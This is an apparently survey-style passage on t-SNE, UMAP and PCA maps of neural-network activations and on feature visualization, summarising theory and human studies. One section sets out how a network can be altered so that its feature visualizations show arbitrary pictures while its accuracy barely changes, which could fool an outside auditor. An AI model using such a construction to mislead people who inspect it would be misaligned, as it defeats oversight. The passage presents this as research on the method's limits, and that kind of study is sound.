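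The right value also depends on the size of the sample. Fifteen neighbours out of a million activation vectors cover a smaller region of the representation space than 15 out of 100,000, so with the same setting, an atlas made from the larger sample is more local. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (Marcílio-Jr and Eler, 2026) uses hierarchical UMAP, which draws a separate layout at each of several scales, to browse SAE features.

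UMAP's **minimum distance** setting controls how tightly points can pack. UMAP chooses a and b by fitting the similarity curve to one that stays at 1 up to the minimum distance and decays exponentially beyond it, so moving points closer than this barely increases their similarity. McInnes and colleagues call the setting essentially aesthetic. But in an activation atlas, the grid is applied after the layout, so a small minimum distance crowds the points into fewer cells and each cell averages more vectors.

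The distance measure determines which points count as neighbours. A faint patch of fur might give the activation vector (1, 0), a vivid one (3, 0) and a patch of grass (0, 1). By Euclidean (straight-line) distance, the faint fur is nearer to the grass, at 1.41, than to the vivid fur, at 2. By cosine similarity, the two fur vectors are identical. Cosine similarity therefore suits a map of what a patch contains, and Euclidean distance suits one that should also show how strongly the layer responds.

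### Initialization

Gradient descent needs a starting layout. Van der Maaten and Hinton started t-SNE from random positions close to the origin. By default, UMAP starts from a spectral layout (Laplacian eigenmaps), which minimizes the sum of the graph's squared edge lengths while preventing the points from all collapsing to one. This layout alone often gets the large-scale arrangement right.

McInnes and colleagues said that UMAP arguably preserves more global structure than t-SNE, and Becht and colleagues supported this in a 2019 comparison on single-cell data. Kobak and Linderman (2021) reran that comparison in *Initialization is critical for preserving global data structure in both t-SNE and UMAP*, adding the two combinations it had left out: UMAP with a random start, and t-SNE starting from the first two principal components. The three datasets in the comparison each contain between 320,000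 and 820,000 cells.

| Measure | Dataset | UMAP, random start | UMAP, eigenmaps start | t-SNE, random start | t-SNE, PCA start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of distances on the plane with original distances | First | 0.41 | 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.59 |
| | Second | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.66 |
| | Third | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Reproducibility of large-scale layout on subsamples | First | 0.24 | 0.94 | 0.29 | 0.95 |
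| | Second | 0.21 | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.98 |
| | Third | 0.22 | 0.49 | 0.06 | 0.92 |

Both methods preserve distances poorly from a random start. From an informative start, UMAP does better on the first dataset, t-SNE does better on the second, and they are nearly level on the third. Kobak and Linderman conclude that there is no evidence that the UMAP algorithm itself preserves global structure better. The table supports their conclusion, at least for data of this kind. An informative start does not always preserve distances well, since neither correlation is above 0.30 on the third dataset.

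They give a simpler demonstration with 7,000 points on a slightly noisy circle. From a random start, t-SNE drew a knot, and UMAP drew a tangle with several breaks. From an informative start, both drew a circle. Even with early exaggeration, the long-range forces created by t-SNE's heavy tail weren't enough to untie the knot, although van der Maaten and Hinton had argued that these forces can reunite clusters separated early on. *UMAP Is Spectral Clustering on the Fuzzy Nearest-Neighbor Graph* (2026) says UMAP fails because each update concerns a single edge, so the updates cannot supply a global arrangement that the start lacks. For t-SNE, *On the continuum limit of t-SNE for data visualization* (2026) points to the many local minima of the loss, which make the result depend heavily on where the descent begins.

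The starting positions and the distance measure can also work together. In *Preserving global structure*, an example in the documentation for the t-SNE software package openTSNE, standard t-SNE places points of the same type on opposite sides of the map. Switching to cosine distance does not fix this. Starting from PCA helps, and combining it with cosine distance helps more.

### PCA as a linear alternative

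PCA finds the direction u₁ along which the vectors vary most, then the direction u₂, perpendicular to the first, along which they vary most of what remains. The position of a vector x on the plane is

y = (u₁ · (x − x̄), u₂ · (x − x̄))

where x̄ is the average vector. Each coordinate is a weighted sum of the neurons' activations, so both axes have a fixed meaning, unlike those of t-SNE and UMAP. There is no random start and no perplexity to choose, and the same formula places any new vector.

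PCA also makes the opposite kind of error. Because it is a projection, it never lengthens a distance, so the three neighbours in the example would land at most 1, 2 and 3 away. But a vector 100 away could land on the same spot if it differs only in directions that PCA has dropped. The t-SNE loss most heavily penalises separating close neighbours, whereas PCA is best at keeping very different vectors apart. PCA flattens a curved surface folded through the representation space, so its layers land on top of one another.

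Researchers often combine PCA with t-SNE. Van der Maaten and Hinton, for example, used PCA to reduce their data to 30 dimensions before running t-SNE, which speeds up the distance calculations and removes some noise.

It is easy to state what share of the variance a PCA plane leaves out. *Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) used UMAP to lay out tokens, describing each by 16 numbers, one for each attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) in a small language model. Each number measures how changes to that head's weights would affect the prediction of the token. The first principal component accounted for about 99% of the variance early in training and 95% at the end. This explained why the UMAP layout was long and thin. Wang and colleagues drew the principal directions over the layout.

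PCA can also expose an artefact of UMAP. In the worm data, the seam cells look almost like a single line under UMAP, but they spread out in two dimensions in the PCA plot.

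## What a two-dimensional layout can and cannot preserve

Separate islands on a t-SNE map of activations do not always mean that the network sorts its inputs into separate groups, though readers usually conclude that it does. Theorems show that clusters appear on the map when they are clear enough in the data, but t-SNE can also produce distinct clusters from data that is barely clustered.

### Clear clusters do appear

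Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018), in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*, first define what it means for a plot to show a cluster. Any two points of the cluster must be at most half as far apart as either of them is from any point outside it. They then prove that t-SNE with early exaggeration will, with high probability, show every cluster if the data meet three conditions:

- Within a cluster, the squared distances are mostly close to a single value.
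- Squared distances between clusters exceed that value by a margin that grows with the logarithm of the number of points.
- No cluster has less than a tenth of the average number of points.

Clusters can meet these conditions while lying close together. In 10,000 dimensions, a typical point in a bell-shaped cloud with a standard deviation of 1 along every axis is about 100 from the centre. If two such clouds have centres only 40 apart, the squared distance between two points is about 20,000, give or take 300, when they come from the same cloud, and about 21,600 when they come from different clouds. The two ranges hardly overlap, and t-SNE can use the difference. According to Arora and colleagues, the separation that t-SNE needs grows roughly as the fourth root of the number of dimensions, while the separation that a random projection onto the plane needs grows as the square root.

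Arora and colleagues' proof builds on *Clustering with t-SNE, provably* (Linderman and Steinerberger, 2017), which showed that each cluster shrinks exponentially fast on the plane during early exaggeration. Two clusters could still shrink onto the same spot, although Linderman and Steinerberger considered this extremely unlikely from a random start. Arora and colleagues ruled it out, for data that meet their conditions, by tracking the clusters' centres.

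Clusters shrink more slowly when there are more points. Linderman and Steinerberger estimate that each step multiplies a cluster's size by about 1 − αh/n, where α is the exaggeration factor, h the step size and n the number of points. With the common settings α = 12 and h = 200, a cluster among 20,000 points shrinks by 12% per step. Among a million points it shrinks by only 0.24% per step, so after 250 steps it would still be about 55% of its original size. The theory therefore gives little reason to trust a t-SNE layout of a million activation vectors unless the user raises these settings.

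The theorems also describe the layout at the end of early exaggeration rather than the finished plot. Li and Mossel (2026), in *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE*, found that the two looked very different in their experiments. The theorems' conditions are demanding, and some real datasets with clusters violate them. Haridas and Murray (2026), in *On the Abundance of Critical Points of the t-SNE Energy*, cite 2021 work by Yang and colleagues in which t-SNE failed to show the clusters in such datasets at any perplexity they tried, and a lower loss sometimes came with a worse picture. Activation vectors may well violate the conditions too, since groups such as dogs and wolves shade into each other and some kinds of patch are far more common than others.

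### Strong and weak clusters can give the same plot

Someone reading a map has to reason in the other direction, from the plot to the data. Bergam and colleagues prove that a t-SNE plot does not reveal how strong the clusters in the data are. The proof relies on the fact that adding the same amount to every squared distance leaves the neighbour probabilities unchanged. The perplexity doesn't change either, so t-SNE settles on the same bandwidth as before. For the point with neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 3, adding 100 has this effect:

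| | Before | After adding 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distances | 1, 4, 9 | 101, 104, 109 |
| Distances | 1, 2, 3 | 10.05, 10.20, 10.44 |
| Farthest distance divided by nearest | 3 | 1.04 |
| Neighbour probabilities | 0.81, 0.18, 0.01 | 0.81, 0.18, 0.01 |

Moving each point in a dataset √50 along its own new axis adds 50 + 50 = 100 to the squared distance between every pair of points. All the neighbour probabilities stay the same, so the loss of every possible layout does too.

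The silhouette score measures how far this weakens the clusters. For each point, a is the average distance to the rest of its own cluster, b is the average distance to the nearest other cluster, and the score is (b − a) / max(a, b). If all distances are 1 within clusters and 3 between them, the score is 0.67. After the shift, the score is 0.04, but the plot is the same. Bergam and colleagues prove that such a shift can reduce the score of any clustered dataset to any fraction of its original value. They built an "impostor" dataset this way from gene-activity data for 2,638 blood cells, and its t-SNE plot was practically indistinguishable from the original. The UMAP plot also changed little, although some clusters moved.

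The shift keeps the neighbours in the same order of distance. If b is closer to a than c is, it is still closer after 100 is added to both squared distances. A cluster on a t-SNE map can therefore be evidence that its members are closer to one another than to other points, but not of how much closer.

These proofs show that misleading datasets exist. The exact construction needs almost as many dimensions as points, so a million activation vectors with 512 numbers each cannot form it. But ordinary noise spread over many dimensions has nearly the same effect, because it adds a similar amount to every squared distance. In the example of the two clouds, the typical distance between clouds is also only about 1.04 times the distance within them. Arora and colleagues would count a plot that shows these clouds as two clean clusters as a success, while Bergam and colleagues would call the clusters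 exaggerated.

The right description depends on where the 20,000 comes from. If it is irrelevant noise, removing it helps, as Bergam and colleagues acknowledge. But if the vectors for dogs differ from one another almost as much as they differ from the vectors for cats, and the network uses those differences, the plot hides most of what the layer represents about dogs. Reducing the data with PCA first breaks the exact invariance, but Bergam and colleagues still obtained similar plots from clusters of very different strength.

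### Data with almost equal distances

The same trick shows that t-SNE is unstable. Shrinking any dataset and then adding a constant to its squared distances makes all the distances nearly equal but leaves the plot unchanged. Every plot that t-SNE can produce can therefore come from almost equidistant points. This means that any two plots, however different, can come from datasets whose squared distances differ by an arbitrarily small percentage. Bergam and colleagues demonstrated this with 200 equidistant points, where changes of no more than 1% produced a range of very different plots. UMAP was also unstable on the same data.

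This matters more for maps of SAE features than for maps of activations. Most pairs of decoder directions in a large dictionary are nearly perpendicular, so if the directions all have length 1, most distances are close to √2. If a feature has a few similar features, for example at a cosine similarity of 0.5, those neighbours are fairly reliable because they are only a distance of 1 away. If it has none, its nearest neighbours depend on small differences in distance, and training the SAE again could change them.

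Li and Mossel prove that if all distances between points are exactly equal, the t-SNE layout with the lowest loss puts every point in the same place. For random points on a high-dimensional sphere, the best layout squeezes nearly all of them into a tiny disc. The second result assumes the same fixed bandwidth for every point, which makes almost all neighbours about equally likely. With an ordinary perplexity of 30, t-SNE would instead pick out a few dozen neighbours for each point, even if they were only slightly closer than the rest, so the second result doesn't apply to the usual settings.

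Gradient descent may also stop somewhere other than the best layout. For data with perfect radial symmetry, Haridas and Murray construct infinitely many layouts where the gradient is zero, some with clusters that are not in the data. Their proof assumes two conjectures. It also doesn't show that all of these layouts are stable, so descent might not stop at many of them.

### Outliers and added points

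For each point, t-SNE's neighbour probabilities add up to 1, even if the point is far from everything. An isolated activation vector is therefore still assigned neighbours, and t-SNE pulls it towards them in the layout. Bergam and colleagues measure how isolated a point is by dividing the gap between it and the other points by the diameter of those other points (or by 1, if the diameter is smaller). They prove that in a finished t-SNE plot with many points this ratio cannot exceed about 3.3, whatever the data. In practice they seldom saw a ratio above 0.2.

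In a test on 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, PCA kept most of the fraudulent records apart from the others, but t-SNE mixed them in. UMAP tended to put outliers inside clusters, while t-SNE often left them at the edge. The bound on t-SNE holds for every dataset, including activations. A very unusual activation, which might be what someone looking for a network's failures wants to find, will look ordinary on the map. In an activation atlas, it will then be lost when the activations in its cell are averaged.

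A point in the middle of the data can distort a layout more than one far outside it. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two clouds in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed two clusters. They then added one point at the mean of all the others, and the clusters disappeared from the plot. The squared distance between two points from the same cloud is about 4,000, but the squared distance from either to the mean is only about 2,000. The new point therefore became the nearest neighbour of almost every other point, and t-SNE pulled them towards it. The PCA plot hardly changed. UMAP was less sensitive to a single added point, though several could change the shape of its clusters considerably.

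The effect also appears with vectors from a language model. Bergam and colleagues took 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics, each represented by 1,024 numbers from RoBERTa. Adding 220 points near the middle of the data halved the silhouette score of the t-SNE plot, while adding 1,100 distant outliers did not reduce it. An adversary could exploit this, but a mapmaker could also cause the same problem by accident, for instance by adding cluster averages to the dataset before running the layout to mark where they fall.

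### Why a plane has too little room for neighbours

Since rank order survives the shift, one might hope that a good layout could at least keep neighbours close and everything else further away. Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025), in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, ask how many dimensions this takes for any method at all. They represent the data as a graph with an edge between each pair of neighbours. A layout α-preserves the graph if there is some distance r such that

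- neighbours are less than r apart, and
- points that are not neighbours are at least αr apart.

If α is 1 or more, a reader can recover the whole graph from the layout by connecting every pair of points less than r apart. A smaller α allows some non-neighbours to be closer together than some neighbours.

A star-shaped graph shows where the difficulty comes from. One point, the hub, is a neighbour of all the others, and none of the others are neighbours of each other. The others must all lie within r of the hub and at least αr from each other. With α = ½, a plane has room for at most 25 such points, because discs of radius r/4 centred on them cannot overlap and must all fit inside a disc of radius 5r/4. In d dimensions the same argument gives at most 5ᵈ points, so a star with a million points needs at least nine dimensions. The point that Bergam and colleagues added at the mean of their data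 was such a hub.

Snoeck and colleagues prove that most graphs are crowded in a similar way. In a graph chosen at random from all those with n points, any two points are almost certainly either neighbours or share a neighbour, so the whole layout has to fit within a small radius. The graph also has no very large groups in which all the points are neighbours, so the layout can't save space by putting such groups on a single spot. The number of dimensions must therefore grow at least in proportion to log n. Exact recovery in ordinary Euclidean space takes many more dimensions, at least about n/15 for most graphs, or about 66 for 1,000 points.

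In a graph chosen this way, each point is a neighbour of about half the others, which is very unlike the neighbour graph that UMAP builds. Snoeck and colleagues therefore also consider random graphs in which every point has the same small number of neighbours. The number of dimensions these graphs need still grows almost as fast as log n.

Some graphs do fit in two dimensions. A group whose members are all neighbours of one another can go on a single spot, and a chain or ring of neighbours fits on a plane. The activation vectors for a curve shown at every possible angle might form such a ring. If every point is a neighbour of everything in its own cluster, and α is at most 1, the bound depends on the number of clusters instead of the number of points. But if α is above 1, meaning the layout separates neighbours from non-neighbours with a margin, even perfectly connected clusters typically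 need a number of dimensions that grows with log n, because of the edges between clusters. This doesn't contradict the theorem of Arora and colleagues, which is about which cluster a point belongs to, not its individual neighbours.

A result about most graphs may not hold for most datasets, however, because the neighbours of an activation vector aren't random. Two patches that both resemble a third usually resemble each other. Snoeck and colleagues leave open how well a plane can preserve data that lie on a smooth surface, and what share of neighbourhoods it can keep when it can't keep them all. So far the answers come from measurement. For example, t-SNE kept 34% of nearest neighbours for handwritten digits, and UMAP kept about 12%.

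Arvanitakis, Chatziafratis and Luo (2026), in *Provable Accuracy Collapse in Embedding-Based Representations under Dimensionality Mismatch*, study rank order using comparisons of the form "i is closer to j than to k". A random layout gets half of these right. They show that for any D of at least 240, there are sets of comparisons that some D-dimensional layout satisfies perfectly, but on which no layout with fewer than a certain fraction of D dimensions does noticeably better than chance. This is a worst-case result. They drew the comparisons at random, so the sets contain no pattern that a smaller layout could exploit, and a layer that groups similar images should do better.

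The lack of room also creates false neighbours. Among n points in a disc of radius B, most have another point within a distance of roughly B/√n, even though they may have had no close neighbours in the original space. Li and Mossel prove that any method that maps random points on a high-dimensional sphere onto a disc places nearly every point very close to one that was originally far away.

### The dispute over single-cell maps

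Biologists, who use t-SNE and UMAP to map cells by gene activity, disagree about how much these distortions matter in practice. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, call such maps "counter-productive" for exploring data. Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reply that exploration is what the maps are good for.

Chari and Pachter compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours before and after the layout and found an average Jaccard distance above 0.7, which corresponds to fewer than 14 neighbours in common. Lause and colleagues used ten neighbours and found that every method kept fewer than 40% of them. Both groups accept that the maps distort distances, and neither recommends using positions on the plane for further calculations.

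They disagree first about how to measure success. Chari and Pachter trained a neural network, which they named Picasso, to arrange cells in the shape of an elephant. They then measured how well each layout preserved the distances between cell types and the spread within each type. The elephant did about as well as t-SNE and UMAP, or better, from which they concluded that the shapes on the usual maps are arbitrary. Lause and colleagues reproduced these numbers but objected that both measures concern distances. They added others:

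| Measure | t-SNE and UMAP | PCA and the elephant |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours on the plane that have the same cell type | Above 90% | Below 62% |
| Original ten nearest neighbours still among the ten nearest | 15% to 40% | Below 5% |

Most of a cell's neighbours on a t-SNE or UMAP map were not among its nearest neighbours in the original data, but nearly all are cells of the same type. This refutes the claim that the maps are no better than an elephant-shaped layout. The cell types came from clustering the same data, which could favour methods that exaggerate clusters, so Lause and colleagues repeated the test on simulated cells of known type and got the same result.

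They also found that cell types had much higher silhouette scores on the plane than in the original space. They take this as a sign that distances in the original space are unreliable because it has so many dimensions, and that preserving them may be undesirable. But under the theorem of Bergam and colleagues, exaggerated clusters would also produce higher scores, so the scores alone can't show which explanation is right.

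The other disagreement is about how people use a map. Chari and Pachter changed the number of neighbours from 5 to 50 and saw groups of cells appear under one experimental condition but not the other, then disappear again. A researcher who adjusts the settings until the map looks right may only be confirming what they already believed. Seeing an algorithm's clusters well separated on the map is not an independent check either, because common software uses the same neighbour graph for both the clustering and the layout. Chari and Pachter prefer to draw a purpose-made figure for each question and treat an overall map as a cartoon, to be shown after the analysis. Lause and colleagues would use the map to form hypotheses and then test them in the original space. They deliberately answer only the elephant argument, so the objection about settings stands, although those tests would deal with much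 of it.

The share of neighbours with the same class is a fairer test of a layout for image classifiers than in biology, because people defined the ImageNet classes without clustering the activations. But it tests only distinctions that someone has already labelled. If a map shows an unexpected island, there is no label to compare it with, and a high score on the known classes is weak evidence that the island is real.

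## Turning a region of the map into a picture

A program builds the picture in each atlas cell from random noise, not from photographs, adjusting the pixels until the network's activation points in roughly the same direction as the cell's average vector. Many images would meet this condition, and the program's settings affect which one the reader sees.

### Optimizing an image

Feature visualization changes an input image while keeping the network's weights fixed, the reverse of training. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) describes the standard method. The program feeds random noise to the network and measures the response of a chosen neuron, or of any weighted combination of neurons. It computes how that response would change with each pixel, adjusts the pixels slightly to increase the response, and repeats. Most of the pictures in the article took 2,560 steps.

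Without further constraints, the result still looks like noise, even though the neuron responds strongly to it. One reason is that InceptionV1 takes 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers as input, and the effects of tiny changes to each can add up to a large response without forming a recognizable shape. Adversarial examples, which are images with small alterations that fool a classifier, work in a similar way.

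The network's design also adds a regular pattern. Suppose a layer moves a filter three pixels wide along a row, two pixels at a time. Every second pixel falls under two placements of the filter and the pixels between fall under only one, so the gradient tends to alternate between large and small values. In two dimensions, this produces a checkerboard. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert say they do not fully understand the noise, but they consider such layers an important source of it.

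Researchers use two main remedies. The first describes the image as a sum of waves (its Fourier transform) instead of as pixels. The program adjusts a coefficient z for each wave, and the image contains that wave with strength wz, where the fixed scale w is larger for coarse waves than for fine ones. In photographs, strength falls roughly in inverse proportion to frequency, so w can be 1/frequency. Under plain gradient ascent, each step then changes the wave in the image in proportion to w² times the gradient, because w scales both the gradient that reaches z and the effect of z on the image. A wave with 100 cycles across the image therefore grows 10,000 times more slowly than a wave with one cycle, if the network is equally sensitive to both.

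This scaling changes the path the program takes, and therefore which of many good solutions it reaches first, but not which images score highest. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert could not tell whether the scaling only speeds up the search or also steers it towards smoother images.

The second remedy is to transform the image at random before each step, by shifting it by up to 16 pixels, rescaling it by up to 5%, rotating it by up to 5 degrees and then shifting it again by up to 8 pixels. A pattern that depends on exact pixel positions loses its effect on the network after a small shift, but an ear or a wheel does not.

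Stronger constraints give more realistic pictures. Some researchers search only among images that a generator trained on photographs can produce. But a convincing dog in such a picture may have come from the generator rather than from the network under study.

### The atlas objective

To picture a direction v, the usual objective is the dot product h · v, where h is the activation vector that the image produces at one position. The dot product can be large because h points the right way or simply because h is long. Carter and colleagues therefore multiply it by a power of the cosine similarity:

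score = (h · v) × cos(h, v)ⁿ

For a target v = (1, 0) and n = 4, two candidates compare as follows:

| Activation h | Dot product | Cosine | Cosine to the fourth power | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 3 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| (2, 0) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The dot product alone is higher for (3, 3), which activates a second neuron absent from the target. The full score is higher for (2, 0). If the cosine similarity were only raised to the first power, (3, 3) would still score higher, 2.12 to 2.

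Gilboa and Gur-Ari also use the fourth power, but they never let the cosine in that factor fall below 0.1. Without this limit, the optimization could stall at the start, because the initial random noise may be almost perpendicular to the target, where the fourth power and the gradient are both nearly zero.

Doubling the length of a cell's average activation v doubles every candidate's score without changing their order, so the picture depends only on the direction of v. A cell of faint fur patches and a cell of vivid ones would get much the same picture if their averages pointed the same way. The score also keeps rising as the candidate's own activation h gets longer, so the picture may show the pattern more intensely than any photograph in the cell.

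Carter and colleagues call this process feature inversion, though in a stricter sense inversion means finding an image whose activation matches the target in both length and direction. If the target is (1, 0), an activation of (1, 0) is the best match under strict inversion, but (2, 0) gets a higher atlas score.

### Whitening

Some neurons vary much more than others, and many rise and fall together, so the cloud of activation vectors is long in some directions and thin in others. Whitening rescales the space until the cloud is equally wide in every direction. Gilboa and Gur-Ari whiten each cell's average before making its picture.

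Suppose two neurons vary independently, with standard deviations of 10 and 1, and a cell's average activation is (10, 1). An image that produces (10, 0) has a cosine similarity of 0.995 with this target, so activating the second neuron would barely increase the similarity. Dividing each activation by its neuron's standard deviation changes the target to (1, 1) and the image's activation to (1, 0). The similarity is now 0.71, and activating the second neuron would increase it substantially.

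Carter and colleagues found that whitening can improve the pictures but wrote that they "don't yet fully understand this phenomenon". A plausible explanation is that the directions in which activations vary most are active in many patches, so without whitening they would dominate most cells' pictures and hide the differences between cells. But whitening also enlarges directions in which the activations barely vary, including any small random error in a cell's average. In a cell with only a few vectors, some details of the picture may come from that error.

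### Synthetic images and exemplars

The obvious alternative to a synthetic picture is an exemplar, a real input from the dataset. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert argue that optimization can separate what causes a response from what accompanies it. If a neuron responds to dogs' eyes, its exemplars will show whole dogs, but an optimized image need not include the rest of the dog. Optimization can also show combinations that no photograph contains.

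A single optimized image can still mislead. For one neuron in layer mixed4a, the image showed eyes and downward curves, which suggested the top of a dog's head. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert then optimized several images at once, penalizing similarity between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, but all had fur texture, suggesting that the neuron responds to fur. The exemplars supported this reading, including a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

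The penalty can also create artefacts. Stray eyes, for example, may appear only because they make one image different from the rest. An atlas shows a single picture per cell, so it avoids this problem but still has the original one.

### How well people can predict a neuron's response

If a picture explains a neuron, seeing it should let people predict which new images activate that neuron. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this with InceptionV1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). Participants saw reference images for one channel (the same neuron at every position) and chose which of two new photographs activated it strongly. The references were either photographs or synthetic images made with the method of Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert.

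The first experiment had ten participants, who saw nine strongly and nine weakly activating references. A second experiment had 23 participants and included a version with only one strongly activating reference. Experts did no better than lay people, and channels the researchers had picked for their clear visualizations gave no significant advantage over random ones.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested the claim that synthetic images isolate causes. They took a photograph that strongly activates a channel and made two versions of it, each with a plain square covering a different part. Participants, mostly recruited online, had to say which version activated the channel more. The table gives the share of correct answers in both studies; guessing would give 50%.

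| References shown | Choosing a photograph, 18 references | Choosing a photograph, one reference | Predicting the effect of a covered patch, nine references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 92% | 73% | 66–67% |
| Synthetic images | 82% | about 65% | about 67% |
| None | Close to 50% | Not reported | 60% |

Synthetic images clearly provide some information, but photographs provide more in the first task and about as much in the second. The second result counts more against synthetic images, because that task was meant to suit them. Showing both kinds together did not help. A simple rule, choosing the version that left more of the main object visible, scored 63% without using any references.

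Photographs arguably have an unfair advantage in the first task because the participants were also judging photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that such explanations are meant to predict how a network handles natural inputs. That seems right for an atlas too, since its cells summarize activations from photographs.

Neither study tested an atlas. Both used single channels, while an atlas cell represents a combination of neurons, which might be easier or harder to recognize. The condition closest to an atlas used a single reference, and there synthetic images raised accuracy only about 15 points above guessing.

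In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) extended the first task to 767 units in nine networks and collected more than 130,000 responses. Photographs again helped more than synthetic images wherever they compared the two. For two of the networks, they then made the task harder by drawing test images from around the 99th percentile of a unit's activations instead of the very top. Accuracy fell sharply with photographs and almost to chance with synthetic images. If exemplars all come from the top of a unit's range, then even good ones mostly explain that part of the range. This limits their use for atlases, because an atlas cell contains many ordinary activations.

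### Networks altered to give false pictures

*Feature Visualization* uses an optimizer to generate pictures unlike any the network receives in normal use. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues exploited this difference in *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) to make a network whose pictures are unrelated to its ordinary behaviour.

They started with a unit F that responds to feathers and a unit D that responds to doughnuts. They added a small classifier E, which outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image produced during feature visualization. With a large constant k, the circuit works like this:

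B = ReLU(D − kE)

C = ReLU(F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C

For a photograph, the large constant forces B to zero, so A equals F and responds to feathers. For an image being optimized, C is zero and A equals D, so optimization produces a picture of a doughnut. The team replaced every unit in the last layer of InceptionV1 with a circuit like this, and could then shuffle all the layer's pictures or replace them with arbitrary ones, including the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

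A second method needs no classifier. Synthetic images usually activate a unit much more strongly than photographs do, so Geirhos and colleagues added units that stay inactive below the levels synthetic images reach. The synthetic images for all 512 units in one layer of ResNet-50, another image classifier, then became nearly identical, and the network's accuracy did not change.

These methods require someone to alter the network, which matters if a company gives its model to an outside auditor. They would falsify the pictures in an atlas but barely change its layout, because the layout comes from photographs. Exemplars would expose both methods, although Geirhos and colleagues cite work showing that people can manipulate exemplars too.

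For unaltered networks, they compared the activations produced by synthetic images of a class with those produced by photographs of the same class. They scaled the similarity so that two photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. The score stayed near 0 through the first two thirds of InceptionV1's layers, then rose in the last third. In the middle layers, a synthetic image of a cat therefore produces activations about as different from those of a cat photograph as a pizza photograph does. The test covered only pictures of output classes, so pictures of middle-layer activations might match photographs more closely. An atlas maker could check by running each picture back through the network and comparing its activations in earlier layers with those of the cell's photographs.

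Geirhos and colleagues also prove that no method based on maximizing a response can be guaranteed to explain an arbitrary network. They assume that the visualization is perfect and gives the inputs with the highest and lowest response, together with those two responses. Even for a weighted sum of two pixels, each between 0 and 1, this is not enough:

| Function | Response to (0, 0) | Response to (1, 1) | Response to (1, 0) |
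|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9a + 0.1b | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 0.1a + 0.9b | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

Both functions have their minimum at (0, 0) and their maximum at (1, 1), so their visualizations are identical. But an image with only the first pixel on produces nearly the highest response in one function and nearly the lowest in the other. For neural networks in general, the theorem shows that no way of interpreting the visualization can guarantee a better prediction than guessing the midpoint between the highest and lowest response.

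This is a worst-case result. It means feature visualization isn't guaranteed to be reliable, but the method may still be useful, and participants in the human studies did better than chance. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualization to explore a network but not to confirm a hypothesis about it.

### Newer networks and newer methods

The 2017 recipe works poorly on many later networks. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) found in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* that the recipe's pictures for a vision transformer contain far more fine detail than photographs do, however many random transformations are used. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) gives this difficulty with deeper networks and the reliance on tricks as the reasons the technique did not spread further.

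Their method, MACO, separates each wave in the image into its strength (magnitude) and the position of its crests (phase). It fixes all the magnitudes at their average over a set of photographs and optimizes only the phases, so the fine waves can never become stronger than they are in a typical photograph. The image can still vary widely, because the positions of the crests determine most of what people recognize in it. MACO needs only two random transformations, cropping and added noise.

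Fel and colleagues made pictures of ImageNet classes from a vision transformer and gave them to six other classifiers. The classifiers recognized the intended class in 48% to 84% of MACO's pictures, compared with 25% to 62% of the older method's. In a test with 174 people, similar to the one with covered patches, participants made significantly better predictions with MACO's pictures than with the older method's, which were not significantly better than no picture. The vision transformer remained harder to understand than the two convolutional networks. The study did not include exemplars, so it does not show whether MACO's pictures now help people as much as exemplars do.

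The fixed magnitudes also prevent MACO from drawing an unnatural amount of fine texture, even when a network relies on it. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic picture need not be a good explanation. Hamblin and colleagues combined MACO's waves with the cosine-weighted score to make the pictures in their atlas of influences on a single feature.

*Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) applies one optimization framework to both convolutional networks and vision transformers, including their intermediate layers. It also uses the framework to generate adversarial examples, which are closely related to the images produced by activation maximization.

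Other recent work has improved the exemplars instead. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) found that SAE features in early layers often respond to only a few patches of an image, sometimes just one. A whole photograph then gives little idea of what the feature detects, so the paper shows the patches that activate it most strongly. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) does something similar for neurons. Its method enlarges the neuron's activation map to the size of the photograph, blurs it, keeps the area above a threshold, crops to the largest connected region and darkens whatever is left outside the area.

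### What a cell's picture is evidence of

If a cell's picture shows fish scales, a reader can conclude that an image with a scale-like texture pushes the layer's activations in roughly the direction of the cell's average. The reader can check this by running the picture through the network and measuring the cosine similarity between its activations and that average. The photographs in the cell may show fish, roof tiles or chain mail, and the reader has to look at them to find out which.

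The choice of exemplars matters as much as having them. In the earlier example of a cell with 60 fur vectors and 40 grass vectors, the average is closer to fur than to grass, so the nine patches closest to it would all show fur. A reader would think the cell contained only fur. Nine patches chosen at random would include three or four of grass on average, and the chance of getting no grass is about 1%.

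Random exemplars also cover the ordinary activations in a cell, which extreme examples represent poorly. They cannot show which part of a patch matters, but the synthetic picture may help with that, as the fur texture did with the spoon. It is also useful to measure spread, for example as the average similarity between pairs of activation vectors, because nine patches can look unrelated to a person and still have almost the same vector. In that case, it makes sense to look for what the patches share. A low average, as in the cell of fur and grass, suggests splitting the cell before trying to interpret its picture.

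## What maps of vision models have shown

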